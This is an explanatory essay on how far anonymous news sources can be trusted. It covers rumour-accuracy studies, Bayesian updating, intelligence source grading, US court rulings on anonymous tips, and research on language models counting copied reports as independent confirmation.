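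The report may also stop the deal, for example by making employees, customers and suppliers nervous or by causing the negotiators to stop trusting each other. In *M&A rumors about unlisted firms*, Alperovych, Cumming and colleagues (2021) studied 68,044 completed or abandoned deals for unlisted companies, where nobody can spread a rumour to move the target's share price. They estimated that a leak before the official announcement reduced the likelihood of completing the deal by 26%.

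The gap is larger in the raw data, where 35% of leaked deals closed compared with 76% of the others. Part of that gap arises because Alperovych and colleagues classed every deal that the companies never announced as leaked. Their 26% estimate comes from a statistical model meant to separate the effect of the leak from other differences between the deals. The estimate is about whether a deal closes, not whether anyone makes a bid, so it can't simply be added to the 33%. It does suggest that some accurate reports look false because publishing them changed the outcome.

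Other features of the study shift the figure in the opposite direction. A rumour could count as accurate by luck, for instance if a newspaper guessed that one company would bid and an unrelated company did so eleven months later.

The rate also depends on how researchers find the rumours. Ahern and Sosyura's search words may have missed confident reports that never used a term such as "rumor" or "talks", and these were probably more accurate than average. Chou and colleagues started with US companies that a commercial database of deals had marked as the subject of takeover rumours between 1990 and 2008. Of the 281 companies whose rumours they could date from the Wall Street Journal, 128 (46%) received a bid. This figure may be too high, because a deals database may omit rumours that led nowhere. Andres, Bazhutov and colleagues cite several studies with lower rates, in which 70% to 90% of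 takeover rumours came to nothing.

Even within Ahern and Sosyura's sample, the rate varied by year, with 24% of the rumours from 2003 coming true and 49% of those from 2005. A model that used 33% as a fixed score for anonymous business reports would have overestimated the reliability of the 2003 rumours and underestimated that of the 2005 ones. The rate alone also doesn't determine how far a rumour should change a reader's mind, because that depends on how often companies receive bids without any rumour.

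### Named and unnamed sources compared

Comparing the 33% success rate of takeover rumours with the accuracy of ordinary news is unfair. Most stories with named sources describe something that has already happened, such as a council vote or a court ruling, and their errors are often things like a wrong date or a misquoted remark. A takeover rumour predicts a rare event, and a named analyst who predicted takeovers would also be wrong much of the time. To learn how anonymity itself affects accuracy, researchers have to compare named and unnamed people who make similar claims.

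Ahern and Sosyura compared rumours with and without an identified source, but only about 40 of their 501 rumours had one. Their best estimate was that rumours without an identified source had about 1.4 times the odds of coming true. Judging by the error margin they report, the real figure could be anywhere from about a third to almost six times. They describe anonymity as unrelated to accuracy, which is a fair summary of their result. But with so few identified sources, they couldn't have detected even a large difference, so the study doesn't prove that named and unnamed sources are equally reliable.

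Workplace complaints allow a much larger comparison. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports of suspected misconduct and other concerns that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators found 50% of named reports to be at least partly correct, compared with 34% of anonymous ones. The gap was almost the same in each of the two previous years. NAVEX sells reporting systems to employers, so it has an interest in showing that anonymous reporting works.

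Part of this gap may exist because anonymous reports are more often about things that are hard to prove. Only 8% of reports about data privacy were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 74% of all reports on that subject. For discrimination, 40% of reports were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 32% overall. A data breach usually leaves records, but the only evidence of discrimination can be one person's word against another's.

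Investigators also often can't question people who report anonymously. At the median organisation, these people returned to the system after making a report in only 31% of cases. NAVEX leaves out cases closed for "insufficient information", and anonymous reports probably make up a large share of these. If so, including them would widen the gap. However, investigators confirmed a larger share of online reports than of hotline calls (39% against 33%), even though online reports were more often anonymous (71% against 50%).

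Applying the 34% figure to newspapers would be a mistake. An employee who fills in a form without giving a name is an unidentified source, like the dockside77 account, because nobody at the company knows who they are. In the Harwick story, by contrast, the reporter knows the civil servant's name and job, can ring back with questions, and can decide not to publish. These checks ought to make a newspaper's anonymous sources more reliable than a company's anonymous complaints, though the NAVEX data can't show by how much.

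### Leaks from central banks

Central bankers speak both on and off the record about the same decisions. In *Anonymous Eurosystem leaks*, Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder (2023) collected 368 leaks by unnamed insiders about the euro area's monetary policy from 2002 to 2021. To see how traders interpreted each leak, they tracked the prices of contracts that depend on expected interest rates, from five minutes before the leak to 30 minutes after it. They compared the leaks with public statements by members of the European Central Bank's Governing Council, which sets the rates.

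The leaks moved these prices 15% to 30% more than the public statements did. The public statements tended to move prices closer to what the bank later decided, but the leaks usually didn't. Ehrmann and colleagues advise traders to ignore such leaks in most cases.

This is the clearest evidence against unnamed sources in any of these studies, but it doesn't show that the leakers lied. The same economists conclude in their policy brief *The Economics of Public Policy Leaks* (2023) that individual insiders with minority opinions probably placed many of the leaks. An official who has lost the argument inside the bank might truthfully tell a reporter that several colleagues oppose a rate rise. If the bank then raises rates, the leak was still true, but anyone who treated it as a forecast was wrong. Two of the three economists work for central banks, which have good reason to discourage leaks,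 although the method doesn't seem to depend on their views.

Insiders with a motive also seem to start many takeover rumours. *Origins of Rumors*, a study of European securities rules, found that after new regulations made it riskier to spread rumours from inside a company, the number of rumoured deals fell by 40% to 50% where the rules covered the target company and didn't change where they covered the buyer. This suggests that people at the target start a large share of the rumours, perhaps to attract a higher offer or to protect the company from an unwelcome one. They are very well placed to know whether talks exist, but may exaggerate how far the talks have got.

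The rate-setter was at the meeting and the executive has seen the offer, so both were in a position to know. But a reader also needs to know what each source wanted, and whether the claim describes a discussion or predicts its result.

### Politics, famous scoops and famous blunders

None of these figures covers anonymous reports about politics, diplomacy, war or crime, which include many of the stories readers argue about most. A report of a takeover bid can be checked against a public event with a date, but many political claims can't be checked this way. For example, when an unnamed aide describes a president's private anger, the only people who could confirm it may have strong reasons to deny it.

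Whether some political claims count as true also depends on the test. NPR's 2025 report that President Trump was looking to replace Pete Hegseth would count as inaccurate if the test were whether Hegseth lost his job within six months, but accurate if the test were whether the White House had looked at possible replacements, as NPR's editor maintained it had. Anyone calculating a success rate for political leaks would have to choose a test first, and that choice could affect the result more than the quality of the sources.

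An official inquiry can settle whether some of these stories are true. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US election, could legally compel testimony and the release of documents, which reporters can't do. But an inquiry tests only the stories on its subject. Reporters covering a major investigation may also have unusually good sources, or face unusually determined attempts to mislead them. An accuracy rate for stories about Russian interference wouldn't necessarily apply to leaks about a budget or a railway line.

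News organisations could track how often their anonymously sourced stories turn out to be true, but many do little to follow up on claims they have published. Silverman, who studied how news sites handle online rumours, found that they were "inconsistent at best" at returning to a claim after first reporting it. He suggests that a site that put little work into rewriting a rumour has little reason to find out whether it was true. The original article may then stay online for years with no update on whether the claim was true, and a search system can retrieve it as if the question were still open.

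Famous cases show that anonymous sources can be right or wrong, but not how often either happens, because people remember these cases for their outcomes. Defenders of anonymous sources often cite Watergate, while critics cite Jayson Blair or the missile that the Associated Press wrongly called Russian.

Famous cases don't show how often anonymously sourced reports are true. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 such reports, and the public remembers five great scoops and five great blunders. Half of the remembered reports were false, but the other 990 could be nearly all true or mostly false. Adding more famous cases wouldn't help, because the ordinary reports would still be missing.

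Starting from confirmed events causes a similar problem. A researcher who searched for earlier rumours about completed mergers would find only rumours that came true. Ahern and Sosyura could calculate a success rate because they collected the rumours first, including hundreds that most people had forgotten, and then looked up what happened.

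## How far should an unnamed source change an estimate?

How far a report should change an estimate depends on how much more often such reports appear when the claim is true than when it is false. About a third of the takeover rumours in newspapers came true. Although most were false, they may still have been valuable evidence, because without a rumour, the chance of a bid for a particular company might have been only a few per cent.

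### A rumour that is usually wrong can still be strong evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the report is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence against the claim.

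Suppose 3% of comparable companies receive a bid in any given year, which is odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.031. Among companies with a published rumour, a third received a bid, which is odds of 1 to 2, or 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by 0.031 gives a likelihood ratio of about 16.

Of 10,000 companies, 300 will receive a bid this year and 9,700 won't. Suppose newspapers print rumours about 48 of the 300 (16%) and about 97 of the 9,700 (1%). Of those 145 rumours, 48 (33%) come true. Most are false because so many more companies won't receive a bid, even though a company that will receive one is 16 times as likely to be the subject of a rumour.

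If a rumour raises the estimated chance of a takeover from 3% to 33%, an employee of the company would want to know, even though a takeover is still unlikely. So a chatbot shouldn't leave the rumour out just because such rumours are usually wrong.

The same likelihood ratio leads to different conclusions depending on how probable the claim already was. A ratio of 16 raises a 50% chance to 94%, but it raises a chance of one in a thousand to only 1.6%. So a source reliable enough to settle an ordinary question may still leave an extraordinary claim very unlikely.

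### Choosing the base rate

The 3% is an assumption and not a measured rate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed chance of a bid without the rumour | Likelihood ratio needed to reach one in three |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50 |
| 3% | 16 |
| 6% | 8 |
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 2 |

The share of all companies that receive a bid each year would be the wrong base rate for a merger rumour, because newspapers don't choose companies at random. Ahern and Sosyura found that 88% of the companies in the rumours they studied were publicly traded, compared with 38% of the targets in actual mergers. The rumoured companies were also large, with average assets of $12 billion.

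This selection could distort the result in either direction. Very large companies are expensive to buy, so they may be less likely than average to receive a bid, which would make a rumour about one of them stronger evidence than it looks. But reporters may also prefer companies that already seem likely to be sold, such as a struggling retailer whose share price has been climbing for weeks. If such companies have a 10% chance of a bid anyway, the rumour multiplied the odds by only 4.5. A reader who starts from 10% because of the retailer's troubles and then multiplies the odds by 16 would count those troubles twice.

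To measure the ratio properly, researchers would have to match each rumoured company with one that nobody had written about and that had the same size, industry and recent share price on the day before the rumour. The right base rate would be the percentage of these unrumoured companies that later received a bid.

Many news claims have no obvious base rate. For example, nobody has counted how often ministers are privately furious with their colleagues. A reader can still estimate how probable the claim is using a low guess at the base rate and then a high one. If the claim is probable with both, the exact base rate doesn't matter much, but if the results differ widely, a confident conclusion isn't justified.

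### Access, honesty and checking

An anonymous report can be false because the source was mistaken or lied and the newspaper didn't catch it. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on the source's access to the facts, honesty and motive, and on how well the newspaper checks its reports.

The Harwick railway story shows how these fit together. Suppose that the minister wants to close four of the 40 lines under review, and the finance ministry will let her close two of those four. Before any report, there is a 10% chance that she wants to close Harwick. The invented figures below show how often a newspaper would receive and print the story in 1,000 cases where she wants to close a line and in 1,000 cases where she doesn't.

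| | She wants to close it | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate tips | 200 | 0 |
| Tips from people who are mistaken | 0 | 30 |
| Tips from people who are lying | 0 | 20 |
| Stories printed after checking | 160 | 10 (6 mistaken, 4 lies) |

The tips alone have a likelihood ratio of 200 to 50, or 4, which would raise the 10% chance to 31%. The newspaper then prints 80% of the accurate tips but only 20% of the false ones, so its checking multiplies the ratio by another 4, to 16. The printed story therefore raises the chance to 64%.

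Now suppose the story says the source attended the meeting. Most mistaken sources heard the news second-hand, so few would fit this description, but liars can claim to have attended. Perhaps 120 of the 160 accurate stories would include the description, along with one of the six mistaken stories and three of the four invented ones. The ratio becomes 120 to 4, or 30, and the chance rises to 77%.

Better access can raise the ratio to 40 at most, because even if every mistaken story disappeared and all 160 accurate ones remained, there would still be four lies. An honest source is also of little use if they weren't in a position to know, which may have been the problem with the Associated Press's missile story.

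All of these figures are about what the minister wants. Only half of the lines she wants to close actually close, so a 64% chance that she wants to close Harwick means a 32% chance that the line will close. She probably does want to close it, but the aggregator reported this as "Harwick line to close in March", which is probably false.

No newsroom publishes the figures this calculation needs for a real story. But the likelihood ratio still shows that we should ask how often an outlet like this would print a story like this if it weren't true.

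### What a listener loses when nobody can be held to account

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in *Anonymous Assertions* (2013), argues that anonymity weakens a listener's grounds for believing a claim, even if the speaker knows it is true. He starts from ordinary conversation, where people are supposed to have good grounds for what they state as fact, and everyone knows this. (Philosophers disagree about whether good grounds means knowledge or just adequate evidence, but the argument works either way.) A speaker who states something therefore implicitly promises to have such grounds, and the listener can ask "How do you know?" and expect an answer.

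An implied promise isn't enough to justify belief, because people break promises. The listener must also be likely to notice if the speaker were lying or confused. Goldberg lists four kinds of information that help: facts about the speaker, the way they speak, what they say, and the setting. When a statement is anonymous, the listener knows little or nothing about the speaker or how they speak, and may not know the setting either. That can leave only the content of the claim, which is little help to someone who doesn't know the subject.

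Anonymity also protects speakers from the consequences of a false statement, such as losing friends, a job or other people's trust. Goldberg writes that these consequences put more pressure on a speaker when they are severe and when the speaker is likely to be caught. A speaker nobody can identify is very unlikely to be caught. Even a scrupulous person may exaggerate a little more when nobody can check up on them. Listeners can work this out, so they have a general reason to doubt anonymous statements.

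Goldberg accepts that specific evidence can outweigh this general doubt. An engineer who reads an anonymous post about a faulty bridge may recognise details that only somebody who had worked on the bridge would get right. But without such evidence, he argues, someone who hears a claim face to face might be justified in believing it, while an equally well-informed person who reads the same claim from the same source in an anonymous post might not be.

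The weak point in this argument is the assumption that pressure on a speaker is pressure to tell the truth. A civil servant who contradicts the minister under their own name could lose their job for an accurate statement, and a press officer who faces the same risk repeats the official line. Goldberg recognises that many people hide their names because they fear retaliation, and he treats this as a legitimate reason for anonymity, but he doesn't ask whether it could make anonymous claims more reliable. Anonymity probably increases both the number of false statements and the number of true ones that people would otherwise be afraid to make, so its net effect on the likelihood ratio will vary with the subject. Where employers punish honesty, an unnamed admission may be stronger evidence than a named denial.

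Paterson, in *Sincerely, Anonymous*, defines anonymous speech by the deliberate act of blocking identification, because that act doesn't reliably determine what listeners know. Colleagues may easily guess who the civil servant is, while "Jo Marsh, a deputy director" means nothing to most readers, although it does give them a person to hold responsible. On this view, a missing name doesn't by itself determine how much a listener has lost. *Anonymous testimony and epistemic responsibility*, a philosophy thesis from Rhodes University, makes the listener responsible for reaching a justified belief when the speaker is unknown. A chatbot's user will struggle to do this if the answer omits everything the article said about the source.

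### Why it helps that somebody knows the name

Goldberg defines a speaker as anonymous only relative to a particular audience. The civil servant is anonymous to the newspaper's readers but not to the reporter, while the account that posted about the fallen crane is anonymous to everyone.

Goldberg suggests that a "security wall" could allow people to rely on anonymous claims. A person or group hides the speaker's identity from the public, lets through only the claims that deserve it, and takes responsibility for them. A newspaper that follows its own rules on anonymous sources does all of this. The source has something to lose, because a reporter who catches them lying can stop taking their calls. The newspaper also has a reputation to protect, which Goldberg thinks is a large part of why people reasonably trust articles by journalists they have never heard of.

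The News Literacy Project discusses an essay in The New York Times by an unnamed "senior official in the Trump administration". The newspaper told readers that it knew who the author was and that revealing the name would put the author's job at risk. Had the same essay appeared on an anonymous blog, readers would have had no reason to think that an official wrote it. But the newspaper could vouch for the author's position without vouching for everything the author said about the administration.

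A newspaper's vetting makes up for only part of what readers lose when a source is anonymous. Readers still can't compare the claim with what the same person said last year, and people who know the source can't point out that the source wasn't at the meeting described. If the reporter misses a lie, the source faces no public embarrassment. Readers also have to trust that someone is checking, and nobody was in Jayson Blair's case.

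Goldberg's other model is Wikipedia, where contributors can be anonymous because anybody can correct them. The chance of correction might also make an anonymous post more credible on a busy forum full of experts. It offers much less protection in the first hour after a crane has supposedly fallen, when nobody has had time to object.

### How intelligence analysts grade their sources

Intelligence agencies have to use reports from people they can't name to the officials who read them. Many use the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. The person who receives a report gives it a letter for the source and a number for the information:

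| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's past performance, and the number on how well the information fits with what is already known, especially from other sources. A very unlikely report from a trusted agent might receive A5, while a known liar's story might receive E1 if others have confirmed it.

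A new source receives an F rather than an E because having no record is different from having a bad one. A program that gives every unnamed source a low score ignores this distinction.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the number grade is roughly a judgement of how likely the claim is on other evidence, and the letter grade is roughly part of the likelihood ratio. Keeping them separate should prevent double counting. If an analyst raises the number because the source is good, anyone reading the code will count the source's reliability in both grades.

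Analysts struggle to grade the source and the information separately. In a 1968 study, people who assigned codes mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. A later study suggested that they were using the source's reliability as a clue to whether the information was true (both studies are reviewed in Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025).

People also interpret the codes inconsistently. In 1975, Michael Samet asked US Army captains which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given one report about each camp, with different codes. He also asked them how probable an event was, given a report with each code. In a third of cases, a captain's answers to the two tasks either contradicted each other or didn't clearly agree. More recently, Mandel and colleagues asked analysts to judge the same codes twice. The analysts' two answers differed more when the letter and number conflicted,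 as in A5 or E1.

These findings are a warning for anyone designing a similar label for news. "Usually reliable" could mean right 60% of the time to one reader and 90% to another. The code also doesn't separately record how the source knows this particular fact. A reader would rate the civil servant in the Harwick story F and, with no other reports to compare, might rate the claim 6. "F6" would give the reader no information, although the story describes who was in the room and a newspaper has checked it.

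### When American police may act on a tip

American courts have spent decades deciding when police may act on tips from people they can't identify. Police can act without proving that a tip is true. To search a home, they generally need "probable cause", which means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. To stop somebody briefly, they need only "reasonable suspicion", which is a lower standard.

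*Illinois v. Gates*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1983, began with an anonymous letter to the police in Bloomingdale, near Chicago. The writer accused Lance and Sue Gates of selling drugs and said that Sue would drive to Florida on May 3 and leave the car to be loaded with drugs, and that Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it back. A detective found that Lance had booked a flight for May 5. Federal agents watched him land, spend the night in a motel room registered to Sue, and leave the next morning in a car heading north. A judge issued a search warrant, and when the couple got home the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

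The Supreme Court agreed that the letter alone would not have justified a search, because it gave no sign that the writer was honest or had any way of knowing what it claimed. Many courts had required a tip to meet separate tests for the informant's honesty and basis of knowledge. One court had rejected a warrant based on a proven informant's report of seeing cocaine, because he hadn't explained how he could tell it from sugar or salt. The Supreme Court replaced these requirements with a judgement of all the circumstances, in which strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. For instance, a detailed first-hand account can count for more even if the informant's motives are doubtful, and an informant with an excellent record may not need to explain how they know.

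The court still rejected unsupported assurances. It cited an earlier case in which officers swore only that they had "received reliable information from a credible person". That statement gave the judge no way to assess the tip, just as "a source said" gives readers no way to assess a news story.

The writer in Gates persuaded the court by correctly predicting unusual travel plans, which probably came from the couple or somebody close to them. The writer's one mistake was predicting that Sue would fly back, when she drove back with Lance. The legal scholar Erlinder objects that correct predictions of lawful behaviour are almost no evidence that an accusation of crime is true. A resentful neighbour might have known about the trip and invented the drugs. This is a good objection to weak details, but it goes too far. Anyone who knew the couple's secrets would probably know their travel plans,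 while most people inventing an accusation would not, so a correct prediction raises the odds that the accusation is true, though by less if the whole street knew about the trip.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found a 15-year-old who matched the description, searched him and took a gun from his pocket. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled the search unlawful. Anyone passing the bus stop could have described the shirt, and the caller had predicted nothing that the police could test. Finding the gun couldn't justify the search, because the officers had to rely on what they knew beforehand. Justice Ginsburg wrote that a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", not just in identifying a particular person.

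The court accepted an anonymous tip again in 2014, although Erlinder had thought the earlier ruling would end the reliance on anonymous informants. A caller to the 911 emergency line had reported that a silver Ford pickup had run her off a California road, and she gave its number plate. Police found the truck about 19 miles further south, followed it for five minutes, stopped it and discovered 30 pounds of marijuana. In *Prado Navarette v. California*, Justice Thomas called it a "close case" but wrote for a majority of five that police could reasonably suspect drunk driving. He trusted the tip because the caller claimed to have experienced the incident herself, she seemed to have called soon afterwards, and 911 calls can be traced.

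In his dissent, which three other justices joined, Justice Scalia disagreed on nearly every point. Everybody on the road could see the truck, so the caller's accurate description of it didn't support her accusation. Claiming to be an eyewitness didn't make her truthful. The chance of being traced would discourage a liar only if she knew about it. And even if the truck had run her off the road, few dangerous manoeuvres involve a drunk driver. Scalia put the share at 0.1%, which he admitted was a guess. If he was right, even a true report would have left drunkenness very unlikely. The officers had also watched the driver for five minutes and seen no mistakes, which was evidence against the accusation.

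Scalia's reasoning is closer to Bayes' rule, but the majority could reply that drunk drivers probably make up a much larger share of people who force others off the road than of careless drivers overall. The two sides disagreed partly because neither had a measured base rate.

The caller in this case may not have been anonymous. The defence didn't dispute that she gave her name on the 911 recording. But neither she nor the dispatcher who took the call attended the hearing, so prosecutors didn't introduce the recording and the courts treated the tip as anonymous. Her name disappeared as the information passed from one office to another, much as an attribution disappears when an aggregator rewrites a story.

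None of these rulings shows how often anonymous tips are right. Defendants ask courts to throw out evidence only when police have found some, so judges mainly see tips that led to drugs or guns. At the bus stop in Florida, officers searched two other young men and found nothing. If they had found nothing on the third, the case would probably never have reached a court.

### What makes an unnamed source more believable

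Intelligence officers, judges and newspaper editors have different goals, but they all consider how the source knows, how reliable the source has been before, whether the details can be checked, and whether other evidence supports the claim.

A stated basis of knowledge helps most against honest mistakes, because it rules out people who only heard a rumour, but it protects less against lies. An Iraqi informant known as Curveball said he had worked as a chemical engineer on Iraq's biological weapons programme, a job that would have given him excellent access to the facts. His claims became part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, but he had made them up.

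A source's track record is better evidence of honesty, but newspaper readers have to rely on the reporter's knowledge of it or go by the reporter's own record. Accuracy on one subject is also weak evidence of accuracy on another. A civil servant who has been right about five railway closures may know nothing about defence.

Details make an unnamed source more credible when they are hard to obtain and somebody can check them. In an earlier Supreme Court case that Scalia contrasts with the 911 call, a tipster had predicted that a woman would leave a particular building, get into a brown station wagon with a broken tail light and drive to a particular motel, which few people could have known. A vivid description of a minister's anger may be just as detailed, but nobody outside the room can check it. If a program gave sources credit for every kind of detail, it would favour liars who are good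 at making details up.

Corroboration has to concern the part of the claim that is in doubt. If a second source confirms that a meeting about Harwick took place on Tuesday, this supports the idea that the first source had access, but it is little evidence of what the minister said there. Confirmation from several other officials, each with their own knowledge of what she said, would be much stronger evidence.

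Strength on one of these can make up for weakness on another, but multiplying a separate ratio for each would often exaggerate the result. "Attended the meeting" and "knew which room it was in" are largely the same evidence, since anyone who attended would know the room. A prediction would add more. If the source also says that the ministry will cancel a repair contract for the line on Friday, a reader can check then whether it did.

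## When do several reports amount to one source?

A second report of a claim adds evidence only if it could have been right when the first was wrong. The first newspaper to report the Harwick story raised the chance that the minister wants to close the line from 10% to 64%. If another newspaper found its own source and published an equally strong story, the chance would rise to 97%. If it simply copied the first report, the chance would stay at 64%, even after a hundred more copies.

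Readers often can't tell which of these has happened, because a copy has its own web address, headline and date, and sometimes a different byline.

### How one story reaches many outlets

Most copying is legal and sensible. A local newspaper can't afford a reporter in every capital, so it pays a news agency for stories, known as wire copy, and prints them nearly unchanged.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how common copying is in a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 6,877 outlets, dating from 2017 to 2019. Software split the opening of each article into overlapping runs of five words and looked for articles at different outlets that shared most of these runs. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share was probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection it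 was drawn from, and many copies matched articles in the rest.

The researchers then sorted 150 of the matched pairs by the reason for the match, using labels that an AI assistant drafted and that two of them partly checked:

| Kind of copying | What happens | What often gives it away | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | An agency sends one story to all its customers | "AP" or "Reuters" beside the byline or place name | 52 |
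| Shared ownership | Newspapers in one group run each other's stories | The same owner, and often the same byline | 40 |
| Syndication | An outlet licenses a story or column from another | A line naming the original publisher | 22 |
| Press release | Several outlets print one organisation's announcement | Identical quotes, which also appear on the organisation's website | 8 |
| Aggregation | A site republishes another outlet's article | A link or "the Courier reported", if there is any credit at all | 1 |

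The other 27 pairs were false matches caused by text such as login notices. When the researchers removed this text, nearly all the remaining matches in the labelled sample were real, and the overall share was still 18.9%.

Aggregation looks rare here partly because the software could find only near-identical text, and aggregators often rewrite what they take. The articles also predate language models that could rewrite a story in seconds.

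Copying a report does not make it less reliable, so an Associated Press story printed in fifty newspapers deserves as much trust as the same story printed in one. Copies of a press release also leave little doubt that the organisation issued it, but they are no further evidence that its contents are true.

An outlet that repeats a story may have checked it first, so "the AP has confirmed the plan" is stronger evidence than "the Courier reported the plan". But if both outlets rely on unnamed people, the AP may have confirmed the story by calling the same civil servant. One article might call the source "a person familiar with the plans" and the other "a government official", and readers would have no way to know that both meant the same person.

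In circular reporting, a claim comes back to a reporter as apparent confirmation of itself. Suppose a member of parliament reads on an aggregator that the Harwick line will close and mentions it to a reporter at a second newspaper. That newspaper reports the closure, citing "a senior politician". The Courier then writes that another newspaper has confirmed its story. Everyone has acted in good faith and each newspaper has a real source, but the civil servant is still the only person with first-hand knowledge. If the second newspaper had named the politician, somebody could have asked where the politician heard it.

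### What ten reports are worth

Between a fresh report and an exact copy there are many reports that are partly independent. Two reporters might interview different officials who both read the same memo. Statisticians have a formula for this situation, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from earlier work by Clemen and Winkler. If the errors in k reports have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), the reports are worth this many independent ones:

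k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The correlation measures how much the reports tend to err together. It is 0 if an error in one makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely, and 1 if they all contain exactly the same error. Agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated, since accurate reports also agree.

The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates. Suppose several newspapers estimate how many people use the Harwick line, and the error in each estimate has variance σ², which measures how widely the estimates tend to miss. The average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ²/n, because high and low errors partly cancel. Correlated errors cancel less, so the average of k estimates has a variance of σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

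For ten reports, the results are:

| ρ | Calculation | Worth in independent reports | A 10% chance becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / (1 + 9 × 0) | 10 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) | 1.8 | 28% |
| 1 | 10 / (1 + 9 × 1) | 1 | 18% |

The last column assumes weak reports, each with a likelihood ratio of only 2, so the odds double for each independent report. The formula is only approximate here, because it strictly applies to numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors, not to yes-or-no claims. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for one yes-or-no case in which three reports from one source agreed. With a correlation of 0.3, the three were equivalent to 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88.

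When reports are correlated, extra ones soon add little. If the correlation between them is ρ, any number of reports is worth no more than 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reports are worth less than two independent reports.

Nobody publishes the correlation between two news stories, so any figure a model gave for it would be a guess. But the formula still shows that the model should look for a single mistake that could have made all the reports wrong.

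### The Boston arrest that hadn't happened

On April 17, 2013, two days after bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon, CNN, Fox News and the Boston Globe reported an arrest, and the Associated Press reported that a suspect was in custody. The FBI denied the reports that afternoon. Police didn't catch the surviving bomber until the evening of April 19.

These outlets hadn't simply copied one another. The Associated Press had its own anonymous source, a law enforcement official briefed on the investigation. CNN later said it had three credible sources at the local and federal levels. CNN's story would have passed a rule requiring two sources, and software that compares texts would have counted the outlets' stories as separate.

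The sources' errors were probably highly correlated. Investigators had just picked out a possible suspect on video, and CNN had reported this shortly before it reported an arrest. One plausible explanation is that "we have identified somebody" turned into "we have got somebody" as the news spread among officials, several of whom then told reporters. If the correlation was 0.8, four outlets with one source each would have provided about as much evidence as 1.2 independent reports.

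A fifth police source might have repeated the same rumour. A more useful source would have been someone who would learn of an arrest by a different route, such as an official at the court where the suspect would have to appear.

The outlets covering Boston also disagreed, which was a visible reason for caution. NBC's Pete Williams reported that his sources said there had been no arrest. A model that counted reports would have accepted the majority's account, when it should have looked for the reason reporters with good police contacts were hearing opposite things and told its user that the arrest was in dispute.

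### Models that mistake copies for confirmation

Metales and colleagues tested whether language models treat copies as extra evidence. They wrote false claims about invented people, so that the models couldn't know the answers from their training, and attributed the claims to invented outlets. The models had to answer "True" or "False". This is how often they accepted 80 of the false claims:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
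|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

After three reprints, phi4, a small Microsoft model, accepted most of the claims it had rejected after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted more claims, but that increase could be due to chance. The models accepted true claims about invented people at almost the same rates as false ones, which isn't surprising, since nothing in the reports distinguished them.

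Forcing a model to choose between "True" and "False" exaggerates its confidence, but repetition still had an effect when models could also answer "Unsure". With that option, phi4 accepted 33% of the false claims after one report and 96% after three copies.

The note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. It had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and rejected every claim, including all the true ones about invented people. With a single report and no note, it had accepted 64% of the false claims, so it gave a reprinted story less weight than one it had seen only once, even though reprinting doesn't make a story weaker. When "Unsure" was an allowed answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it for every claim that came with the note, which is easier to defend.

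More copies didn't always persuade the models more. For instance, phi4 accepted 90% of the false claims after three copies but only 50% after ten. It also became more doubtful when three identical texts appeared under the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC, perhaps because rivals rarely publish the same words.

Rewording can make repetition more persuasive. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected real web pages on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer. In one version, the documents were different pages. In the other, they were rewrites of a single page. The rewrites changed the models' answers more often:

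| Model | Different documents | Rewrites of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 68% | 77% |
| A Gemini 2.5 model | 64% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 74% |

One or two different documents influenced the Llama model more than the same number of rewrites, but the rewrites had more influence as the number grew. Part of their advantage may come from quality rather than repetition, because GPT-4o wrote all the rewrites, while a set of different web pages is likely to include some rambling ones. Repetition also had less effect when the model had already seen one document on each side of the question. Naphade therefore recommends deliberately searching for pages that disagree, as well as removing duplicates.

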